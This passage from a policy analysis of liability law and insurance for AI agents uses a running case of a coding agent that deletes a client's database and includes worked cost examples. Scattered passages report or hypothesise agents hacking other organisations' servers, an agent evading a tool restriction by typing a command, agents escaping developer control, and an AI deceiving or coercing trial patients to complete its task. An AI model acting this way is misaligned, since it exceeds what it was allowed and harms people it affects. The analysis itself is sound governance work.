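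But existing law often doesn't make the "creators" of AI pay, as Bessent wants. Victims usually claim against the deployer first, and standard contracts then leave most of the loss with the deployer. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is unclear whether the law requires AI companies to keep their models from causing harm, or whether users share that duty. Courts could settle this case by case, but that can take years. Tesla was still contesting a case over a 2019 crash seven years later. To make creators pay reliably, the administration would probably need new liability laws, even if it avoided new safety rules.

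The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new situations, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Lawmakers can adopt both liability and safety rules. Trahan also sponsors a bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte that would require independent audits of large AI developers. The chip card rule combined the two by specifying a precaution and charging whoever had not adopted it.

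### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

The Future of Life Institute (2026) bases its case for strict liability largely on victims' lack of access to evidence. "Victims can't prove what they can't see", it argues, because a few companies make the important design and safety decisions internally. Those companies also use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or repair the model. The institute calls such contracts predatory in a summary of its product liability bill.

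Both complaints have merit, since customers can't inspect a model's training and vendors' standard contracts leave customers with most of the loss. Still, a developer can't see which credential the firm gave its agent. A developer that had to pay for every deletion might refuse cautious customers along with careless ones, or restrict the agent so heavily that the agent lost much of its value. Deployers that expected the developer to pay might take less care. The institute's bills avoid some of these problems, because the ARCH Act covers only disasters and the product liability bill keeps deployers responsible for their part.

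For ordinary losses, the EU's approach seems to handle the problem of evidence better. It requires companies to disclose what they know and presumes a defect if they refuse, but a careful company can still defend itself by showing that its product was safe. The approach would deter harm more effectively if it also covered business losses and limited how far large developers could pass the cost to their customers. The institute's ban on indemnities would help limit how much of the cost they pass on.

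### Should a professional's decision protect the developer?

Lummis's office argues that current rules expose developers to unbounded legal risk "even when trained professionals are using these tools". The argument is persuasive when the professional can check the product's output. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI system cites, and a doctor knows things about a patient that the developer doesn't. Making the developer pay for the professional's mistake would raise prices for careful users and might keep useful tools off the market.

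The argument is much weaker for agents, which may act before the professional decides anything. Even when an agent asks for approval first, the request may omit what the professional needs to know. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a more informative request cut approvals of forbidden actions by more than half. The developer or system provider controls the design of these requests, so a liability shield that required only a professional's approval would give the company a reason to request approval but little reason to make the request informative. Lawmakers could instead make the shield depend on evidence that professionals using the product usually catch its dangerous mistakes.

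## How insurance weakens or restores the incentive

Insurance can remove a party's reason to limit an agent's autonomy, even when courts or contracts hold that party liable for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else covers the losses. But the insurer has a reason to ask what the agent is allowed to do, since it will have to pay if something goes wrong. It can charge more or refuse to sell a policy if it finds the risk too high.

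### What insurance does to the $30,000 gate

Suppose the firm in the running case owes the client the full $2 million and can recover nothing from the system provider. If it had no insurance and enough money to pay, it would build the approval step. The step costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the deletion from 4% to 1%, which lowers the firm's expected liability by $60,000 a year.

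Now suppose the firm buys a policy with a $250,000 deductible, the part of a loss it pays before the insurer pays anything. The step makes the firm three percentage points less likely to pay the deductible, which saves it only $7,500 a year on average, so the firm will build the step only if doing so lowers its annual premium by more than $22,500.

The insurer could afford that discount because it would pay the other $1.75 million of the loss, so the step would reduce its expected claims by $52,500 a year. If it offered a $40,000 discount, the firm would gain $17,500 after paying for the step, and the insurer would gain $12,500.

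An insurer that can't tell which firms have the step has to charge them all the same premium, so each firm can save $22,500 by leaving the step out. Once they all do, each pays about $70,000 in premiums, ignoring the insurer's overheads and profit, and expects to pay another $10,000 in deductibles. If every firm had the step and paid a premium that reflected it, each firm's total cost would be $50,000. Moral hazard thus makes every firm $30,000 a year worse off, and no firm can avoid this loss by being careful on its own.

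A higher deductible would restore the incentive without inspection, but it would have to exceed $1 million, and small firms buy insurance because they can't pay that much.

The insurer can also make the step a condition of cover. This may be more realistic than a discount, because premiums for AI cover can be low. AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* puts the lowest premiums for $5 million of cover at $15,000 to $45,000 a year, though it describes these figures as observations of a new market, so they are only a rough guide. A firm paying $15,000 can't receive a $22,500 discount. Even $45,000 is well below the $70,000 in claims the insurer would expect from a firm without the step, so an insurer that understood the risk would refuse to cover that firm until it added the step.

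### General liability policies

General liability insurance covers a business that injures people, damages property or causes certain other harms, such as defamation. In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect. Insurers can add them to standard policies drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes what each removes:

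- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, which would include a coding agent. But the exclusions probably don't change the outcome of the running case, because standard general liability policies usually don't count electronic data as property. They matter more if, for example, an agent turns off the heating in a customer's building and the pipes burst.

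There seems to be no public count of how many insurers use these forms. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. But an insurer may not use an exclusion after getting it approved. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions at once, but this is weak evidence because Testudo sells AI cover and would gain customers if they did.

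### Policies that don't mention AI

The insurance most likely to cover the firm is technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance, which protects a technology business when a client claims that it did its work badly. Many of these policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover.

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies not designed for agents, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) summarised in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their existing policies.

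Silent cover may be the worst arrangement for gating. The firm takes less care because it expects the insurer to pay, and the insurer hasn't considered agents, so it neither asks about the approval step nor offers a discount for it. The firm keeps some incentive if it doubts that its policy will pay. In the running case, it would still build the approval step if it put the chance of payment below about 57%.

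Insurers are adding explicit terms on AI to policies that used to leave it unmentioned. According to Rosanes, the broker Willis found that professional liability insurers moved between January 2025 and January 2026 towards either expressly covering AI or excluding it completely. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* warns that an insurer can remove cover for AI losses by rewriting a definition or the basic terms of the policy, without adding anything labelled as an AI exclusion. A business might not notice the change until it makes a claim.

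The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further than ISO. Its "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for losses "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI from E&O policies and policies that protect company directors. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It classified 39 of the threats as excluded under Berkley's wording but only three under the ISO forms, which it read narrowly. If the firm's E&O policy contained Berkley's exclusion, the firm itself would probably have to pay for the deletion.

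The insured company could still argue that the loss came from ordinary carelessness with a credential. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* notes that courts read exclusions narrowly, and advises companies to negotiate exceptions for negligence and incidental use of AI. The law firm was writing for policyholders, who benefit from narrow readings. But Berkley's exclusion is worded so broadly that a court might find it hard to rule that the deletion falls outside it.

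### Cyber policies after the summer's incidents

Cyber insurance covers losses such as ransom payments, lost business and the cost of restoring systems after an attack. Most policies require a security event, for example unauthorized access. The coding agent in the running case had a valid credential, so the deletion it carried out might not qualify.

After AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had attacked other organisations, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their policy wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that the insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI. QBE said it would continue to pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said that customers wanted AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new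 cover.

Some executives were discussing targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. The deletion could fall under the second exclusion, while a hack by Alice's assistant would look much more like a traditional cyberattack to the cloud provider's insurer. So a victim of an agent's hacking may find it easier to get paid than a company whose own agent misuses the access it was given.

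### Lawsuits against executives

In October, the *Financial Times* reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over agents that had escaped their developers' control, according to a Chinese summary (金融界, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔*, 2026). Insurance executives feared that leaders of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, could be sued over what their models did. Insurers might then have to pay under directors' and officers' (D&O) policies, which cover executives for claims about how they ran the company.

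Executives can order a gate for every user of a product, so making them personally liable could have a large effect. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance weakens that effect. Excluding AI-related claims from the insurance would strengthen it, although companies usually also promise to cover their executives' legal costs. Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed rising D&O costs and warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

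### When an exclusion leads to more gates

An exclusion returns the loss to the deployer, which can improve its incentives. If the firm's policy excludes AI and the firm can afford to pay, it bears the whole $2 million again and builds the approval step. But if the firm has only $500,000, it can't lose more than that, so the step saves it only $15,000 a year and the firm leaves it out. If the deletion then happens, the client loses the other $1.5 million.

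| The firm's position | Most it can lose | Yearly gain from the $30,000 step, before its cost | Builds the step? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insured, with the same premium either way | $250,000 | $7,500 | No |
| Insured, with a $40,000 discount for the step | $250,000 | $47,500 | Yes |
| AI excluded, with $2 million to pay | $2 million | $60,000 | Yes |
| AI excluded, with $500,000 to pay | $500,000 | $15,000 | No |

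An exclusion is therefore most likely to lead companies to add gates if they have enough money to pay. PYMNTS reports that small and mid-sized firms are the most exposed because they often lack specialised cover. They are also the least likely to have $2 million. Insurance that requires a gate would protect these firms' clients much better than an exclusion would.

For an exclusion to restore the incentive, the firm must also know about it and control a working gate on the agent's actions. If the insurer drops AI coverage at renewal and the firm doesn't notice, the firm has no new reason to act until it makes a claim. An exclusion also doesn't enable the firm to fix a flaw in the agent product.

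Some firms that could pay might still stop using agents altogether because they would not accept even a 1% chance of losing $2 million. That would prevent deletions but also give up the agents' useful work. A large company could instead follow Fenwick's suggestion and use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, to cover losses that other insurers exclude. The loss then stays within the corporate group, so the group keeps its incentive to build gates.

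### Cover written for AI

Businesses can also buy insurance specifically for AI. According to PYMNTS, sellers include Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker. Limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Even the lowest limit is enough for the running case's $2 million loss, if the policy covers that kind of mistake.

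These products cover different risks. Munich Re's aiSure, which has existed since 2018, backs a company's guarantee that its AI will perform as promised, according to Leung and colleagues. Armilla sells liability cover that includes model errors, and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover for harm caused by agents. Leung and colleagues relied mainly on public descriptions, which can overstate what the policy wording covers.

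Some insurers examine their customers much less than others. Independent Agent reported that Testudo's policy would not involve invasive, time-consuming audits. That appeals to customers, and a short questionnaire may be enough for a business that only uses a chatbot to draft emails. But an insurer that asks little about an agent's permissions can't reward a company for narrowing them.

### What AIUC checks before it insures an agent

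AIUC is a San Francisco startup that wants insurance to make agents safer. It publishes a standard called AIUC-1, certifies agents against it and sells insurance for them. When it launched in July 2025, it said its prices would reflect how safe a system was, according to Fortune (2025).

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, goes through its more than 50 requirements. Several concern gates directly:

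- The agent must not take actions outside the scope its operator authorised.
- The company must enforce limits on access and restrict unsafe tool calls.
- A third party must test whether the agent stays within its permitted tools, including when someone tries to manipulate it.
- The company must flag high-risk outputs for human review.
- A named person must approve important changes to the system.

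Certification lasts a year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter. An agent that can execute code must meet more requirements than one that only writes text. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC listed evidence that an assessor of a high-risk system might examine, including the agent's tools, identities and permissions, and the points where a human must approve a step.

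The tests could reveal that the coding agent gets around a tool restriction by typing a command. The system provider would have to fix this to earn the certificate. It is less clear whether the tests would catch the firm's mistake in issuing the powerful credential, because the certificate normally covers the provider's product. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools, data and uses the audit covers. He advises buyers to check that these match what they use.

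An insurer that covers the firm itself could ask about the credential. According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, the risk modelling company CyberCube says cyber insurers are watching whether an agent has only the access it needs, whether safeguards apply before it deletes data or changes systems, and whether the company using it can notice abnormal behaviour. An insurer that checked the first two would find what went wrong in the running case.

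It is hard to tell how much any of this changes the price of insurance. AgentInsured lists certification and the agent's degree of autonomy among the factors insurers consider, and says a recognised certificate shortens the application process. But no public price list shows how much a firm would save by removing an agent's delete permission. Leung and colleagues found that public products don't appear to price an agent's configuration directly, and they recommend that insurers treat configuration first as a condition of cover.

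AIUC also has a commercial interest in the results of its tests. It writes the standard, conducts the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents, so its founders argue that careless certification would cost them money. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Leung and colleagues classify AIUC as a managing general agent, a business that sells and prices policies while other insurers supply most or all of the capital. Those insurers may have more to lose from a bad certificate than AIUC does, and therefore more reason to check AIUC's work.

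### Can insurers regulate agents?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can control risky conduct, sometimes better than governments can. Insurers see many claims, so they can learn which precautions work. They can use discounts, policy conditions, inspections and advice to get customers to adopt them, and they lose money if they judge a risk badly. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers usually do far less to reduce risk than this theory suggests.

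The best argument for insurers in the running case is that they can learn faster than a single firm. One firm would see a deletion only about once in 25 years, while an insurer covering 1,000 such firms would see about 40 a year. If all the firms had an effective approval step, the insurer would see about ten a year, so it would soon know whether the step worked.

An insurer could also influence the system provider. In an earlier example, a provider with 1,000 customers could add the approval step to its product for $500,000 a year. The step would cut an insurer's expected claims by $52,500 for each firm it covered, so an insurer covering just ten of the 1,000 firms would save more than the step costs. It could refuse to insure firms that use the product until the provider adds the step. A single firm has little power to demand this. But the insurer's competitors would benefit from the improvement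 without paying for it, so each insurer might wait for another to act.

Cyber insurance is the closest test of these ideas, and the evidence from it is mixed. Applicants must answer long questionnaires about their security, and those with better safeguards pay less, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard practice to require a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication). It is hard to say how much of this change insurers caused, because companies also wanted protection from a growing number of attacks.

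The Washington think tank FDD (2026) found serious weaknesses in insurance. Insurers rely heavily on companies' reports about themselves, which may be exaggerated. Insurers could check these reports when a company makes a claim, but they generally haven't used claims to enforce accuracy, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or losing customers. FDD also found that few security controls have good evidence behind them.

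In the running case, a firm's incentive to build an approval step can depend on whether the insurer checks for the step when a claim is made. Suppose the insurer gives the $40,000 discount to any firm that says it has the step. An honest firm expects to pay $32,500 for the step and deductibles. If nobody ever checks, a firm that lies gets the same discount and expects to pay only $10,000 a year in deductibles. If the insurer refuses to pay firms that lied, the lying firm has a 4% chance of losing the full $2 million, an expected cost of $80,000. The threat of refusal would then be enough to make lying unattractive, provided the firm had enough money to cover its own losses.

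An insurer that refuses to pay because the firm lied can also punish the wrong party. If the firm has only $500,000, its client, who never dealt with the insurer, bears most of the loss. It would be better for the insurer to check the firm's claims before selling the policy.

Multi-factor authentication was also unusually convenient to require because it is cheap, many companies need the same version, and an insurer can check whether it is on. A restricted credential is similar, since an insurer could test whether the agent can delete a database. An approval step is much harder to assess. An insurer can confirm that the step exists but can't easily tell whether the engineer reads the requests. If people stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the step reduces the insurer's expected claims by only about $9,500 a year, and a discount that small wouldn't persuade the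 firm to build it.

An insurer that set its prices well would therefore prefer narrow permissions to a stream of approval requests. But it is doubtful that insurers can set prices that well. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* finds no public demonstration of how an AI test score translates into the frequency and size of losses. It quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

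Claims data should eventually help, but agents change quickly, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to this year's product. The cause of a loss can also be hard to determine. The actuary Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave sparse records of their actions and may behave differently when given the same task twice.

LawAI published a more optimistic argument by an author who works for AIUC. Its example is car insurance, where companies offer safety training and devices that monitor driving. Insurers of agents could similarly monitor tool calls and watch for a newly granted delete permission. This is promising because an agent's permissions can change the day after an audit. But the insurer would need continuous access to its customers' systems, and some customers would refuse, especially if a competitor offered a policy that didn't require it.

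Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts therefore seem to fit the agent insurance market at the end of 2026 better than Ben-Shahar and Logue's hopes. Insurers have strong reasons to care about gates, and a few examine them, but there is little evidence that insurers charge companies less for building them.

### CSIS's four proposals

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to help insurers do more. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it. He notes that cyber insurance matured without independent verification of companies' security, and makes four proposals for AI:

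- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run a database of AI incidents.
- State insurance regulators would form a working group with the federal government, through their national association.
- The government would introduce a financial backstop in stages, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents.
- Licensed independent verifiers would check AI systems.

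Allen sees insurance mainly as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, so he doesn't judge his proposals only by whether they make agents safer. The backstop would make insurers more willing to offer cover, but it could also add moral hazard, because insurers and AI companies would have less reason to prevent the largest losses if the government paid for them without requiring precautions. The working group could help more modestly by encouraging states to approve exclusions and new policies on similar terms.

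Independent verifiers would address the conflict of interest at AIUC, where the company selling the policy also judges the product. They would still need to inspect the firm's settings as well as the provider's software, or they would miss the credential. If the vendor chose and paid them, verifiers might compete to be lenient, which is the problem Zeltser sees with the auditors of AIUC-1.

The incident database may be the most valuable proposal, because every insurer could use it and none has much reason to build it for its competitors. To help insurers price gates, it would have to record each agent's permissions and which gates were on when the harm happened. Insurers would also need to know how many similar agents ran without causing a loss. Forty deletions by agents with unrestricted credentials would be alarming among 1,000 such agents but much less so among a million, and an insurer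 couldn't tell which was the case from a list of incidents alone.

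## Losses too large for anyone to pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If its agent could cause a larger loss, making the company liable for the full amount gives it too little reason to prevent the loss. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, even if it could pay part of the damages.

### A firm with $500,000

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. That person treats $100,000 of liability the same as $30,000, because they would pay $30,000 either way. An uninsured firm with $500,000 likewise treats the $2 million deletion as a $500,000 loss. It therefore gains only $15,000 a year from the $30,000 approval step and leaves it out.

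The problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, the step is worth its cost only if the firm has at least $1 million. Under negligence, a firm that skips the step has a 4% chance of losing everything it owns, so the step is worth its cost once the firm has more than $750,000. A firm with $500,000 skips the step under either rule.

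Poor firms also use risky agents too much. Suppose the agent earns the firm $40,000 a year. Without the step, the agent causes $80,000 of expected harm, but the firm expects to pay only $20,000 of it. The firm therefore expects to profit from running the agent, even though the agent should be switched off because its expected harm exceeds its earnings.

Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Three quarters of the premium for a $2 million policy would go toward losses the firm could never have paid itself.

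A rich company can create the same problem deliberately by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, and Shavell lists this among the possible remedies. He also suggests making richer parties liable for harm caused by a poorer party they can control. A system provider that had to cover its customers' unpaid damages might refuse to let small firms switch off the approval step. Criminal penalties are another option because the threat of prison can deter an executive who has no money to lose.

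### What the largest AI companies could pay

The largest laboratories can now pay much more than in early 2025. Anthropic's funding announcement of March 2025, for example, valued the company at $61.5 billion. It went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

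The table shows how much of each loss Anthropic and two hypothetical companies could pay if each could turn its entire value into cash.

| Company | Value | One $2 million deletion | 1,000 deletions ($2 billion) | A $10 trillion disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm | $500,000 | 25% | 0.025% | Almost nothing |
| A small system provider | $20 million | 100% | 1% | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |

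Market value overstates what a company can pay, because its shares would probably collapse after a disaster that its own model had caused. The flotation, worth about $81 billion, is a more cautious measure, and it would still cover 40,000 deletions if most of the money went to the company. The largest laboratories are therefore no longer judgment-proof for ordinary agent losses, although their contracts protect them from paying.

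Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster if the damages would exceed what it could pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. If courts valued each death at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A precaution that made this disaster less likely by 1 in 10,000 each year would be worth $1 billion a year to the public but at most $175 million to a company worth $1.75 trillion, so the company would reject it if it cost $200 million.

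Weil adds that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to limit the damage further. If AI caused human extinction, nobody could sue. Executives would still have personal reasons to avoid that outcome, but not because of liability law. Suing several companies together doesn't help much, since Weil estimates that joint and several liability raises the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten.

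Some developers that publish their models' weights are large companies, but others are too small to pay much, or are foreign and hard to sue. A stranger can also alter even a wealthy developer's model and publish the result anonymously, which leaves victims with no obvious defendant. The ARCH Act, the model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, couldn't make a bankrupt developer pay.

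### When one model fails everywhere at once

Insurance can cover large losses by spreading them over many customers, but it works badly if those customers all suffer losses together. The insurer with 1,000 firms and about 40 deletions a year expects to pay $80 million annually. If the deletions are unrelated, more than 60 will occur in only about one year in 1,000, so premiums and reserves of $120 million would almost always be enough.

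Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and once every 25 years a faulty update makes all of them delete their databases. The average loss is still $80 million a year, but the insurer typically pays nothing for decades and then owes $2 billion. With $120 million, it could pay 6% of the claims.

To pay every claim, the insurer would need about $1.9 billion on top of one year's premiums. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium would rise from $80,000 to about $176,000 per firm. This added cost is a good reason to exclude cases where a single model fails at many organisations, as some insurers have discussed.

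Real losses would fall between these extremes, because firms give their agents different permissions and keep different backups. But shared models make simultaneous losses more likely. An update can reach every customer within days, and an attacker who finds a way to manipulate one agent can try it on all the others.

A model developer can reduce this risk by releasing updates to a few customers first. An individual firm can't do this for everyone else, but it can protect itself by giving its agent a credential that doesn't allow deletion, whatever an update does to the model.

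### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. If an AI system caused a small harm that revealed the risk of an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

His example, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces some of them, and they become ill. These patients are alive and able to sue, but a system that deceives people to finish its task might do something far worse in another setting. Weil would give each victim punitive damages of

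S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. CP is this victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages from the system. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and EA is the average EP over all the injuries. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of disaster by 10%, EP is 0.2.

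Suppose the system created a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so N is $100 million. The patients' ordinary damages total $10 million, including $1 million for one patient. That patient would receive $10 million in punitive damages if EP equals EA, or $5 million if EP is half of EA.

Under the formula, some gates would reduce what the company owes much more than others. A filter that stopped the system from lying to most trial patients would reduce ordinary damages but leave N unchanged, so the company would still owe $100 million. Training that made the system less deceptive in general would also reduce N.

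The hack by Alice's assistant would be a good case for these damages, because an agent that breaks into a server to book a class might break into something more important. The damages would suit the deletion in the running case poorly, because the firm could have prevented it by narrowing a credential, which would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. The proposal would therefore mainly affect how model developers train, test and monitor their models.

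To estimate N, Weil would have evaluators list ways the system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. The jury would use the risk that a reasonable person would have recognized when the company trained or released the system. Experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the damages would differ by the same factor.

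A company could also be unable to pay for even the risk of a catastrophe. At $10 million a life, the extinction of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $80 billion, which Anthropic could perhaps pay. But if the chance were above about 1 in 46,000, the expected loss would exceed Anthropic's first-day value, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

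American law is another obstacle. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that courts have never based them on harm that didn't occur. He thinks legislation is more likely than court rulings to change this. Legislation would also warn companies in advance, whereas courts can announce a rule only when a case reaches them. Florida's attorney general wants to limit Tesla's punitive damages to three times the compensation, but the patient in the example would receive ten times.

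Weil concedes that his proposal would work badly if companies expected few small accidents before a large one, or if they learned to prevent the small accidents without making the large one much less likely. A near miss that injures nobody also produces no lawsuit. In a post for LawAI, Weil adds that a laboratory that releases a more capable model may push its rivals to take more risks, and that no court could sensibly hold it liable for what they do.

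### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants legislatures to require developers of advanced AI to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. Before training or releasing a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it, so a developer that underestimated the risk would need the agreement of someone more cautious. The insurer could refuse coverage until the developer added a gate.

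For ordinary losses, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what the insurer can check, as it does with voluntary insurance. Suppose the firm with $500,000 must buy cover for the full $2 million, at a premium equal to the expected loss. If the insurer can check for the approval step, the premium is $20,000 with the step and $80,000 without it. The step costs $30,000 and saves $60,000 in premiums, so the firm builds it. If the agent earns only $40,000, the firm switches it off, because the step and the premium together cost $50,000.

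Compulsory insurance could make the firm less careful if the insurer can't check what precautions it takes. Suppose the firm could get the same protection by spending $5,000 a year to manage a narrower credential. It would do so without insurance because it would save $15,000, but with full insurance and a fixed premium it would save nothing. Shavell proves more generally that fully insured parties take no care if their insurers can't observe it.

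A law could instead require every deployer to have at least $2 million in assets. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out parties with few assets who should be allowed to take part. For example, a small firm might be willing to pay $50,000 a year for a safe agent but not have $2 million.

Compulsory insurance is much less useful for disasters. The largest AI policies offer about $50 million in cover, so a law requiring $10 billion in cover might stop new models. An insurer also can't lose more than it has, and it has no financial reason to worry about a catastrophe after which nobody could make a claim. It would charge only for the smaller harms unless courts awarded punitive damages for near misses.

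### A shared fund like the nuclear industry's

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and created a fund to pay victims up to that limit. As the previous section described, Gregory Allen of CSIS wants a similar backstop for AI. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers:

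- Each plant site has $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
- A surcharge of 5% can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
- Congress decides whether anyone pays for losses above that.

Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens, and then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. The first layer is also cheap, with an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

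Victims benefit because the money is available quickly and operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American nuclear accident has yet required payments from the second layer.

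Critics call the cap a subsidy because it protects the industry from the cost of its worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The cap for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, so victims or taxpayers could bear almost half of a $90 billion loss. Supporters reply that without the scheme, victims might wait longer and receive less.

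The criticism applies even more strongly to a similar cap for AI. A limit of $16.3 billion would be less than 1% of Anthropic's first-day value, so it would remove an incentive the company now has. A cap does little to weaken that incentive only if it exceeds what the company could pay.

Equal sharing would weaken the incentive further, as in the three-party example. Suppose six AI companies divide a $60 billion disaster equally, and one of them can build a gate that cuts the yearly chance of causing it by one percentage point. The gate prevents $600 million of expected harm a year but saves its builder only $100 million. The other five would also benefit, so they might require the gate as a condition of membership, but they would need to inspect a competitor's systems. Charging riskier companies more would also strengthen the incentive.

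The nuclear scheme has never been the only means of keeping plants safe, because every reactor operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI fund without safety rules would help pay for a disaster but do much less to prevent it.

### When regulation works better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules. For AI agents, these considerations support different choices for ordinary losses and for disasters.

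Liability works well when companies know more about a risk than the government does. A firm knows what its coding agent needs to do, and no regulator could write a sensible credential for every client's database. It is less clear who knows more about the risk of disasters. A laboratory knows its own model best, but a regulator could compare several laboratories and require them to share what they find.

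A large laboratory can pay for the damage when an agent deletes data, but a small firm often can't, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. A safety rule doesn't depend on the company's wealth, since it can require a check before anything goes wrong.

Many victims of small losses caused by agents won't sue, and victims of a hack may never find out whose agent did it. Weil argues that people can often trace harm from AI to a particular system, while harm from greenhouse gases is much harder to trace to its source. That is plausible when an agent runs on its developer's servers and leaves logs, but less so for an anonymous copy of a downloaded model. A disaster that destroyed the courts would also rule out lawsuits.

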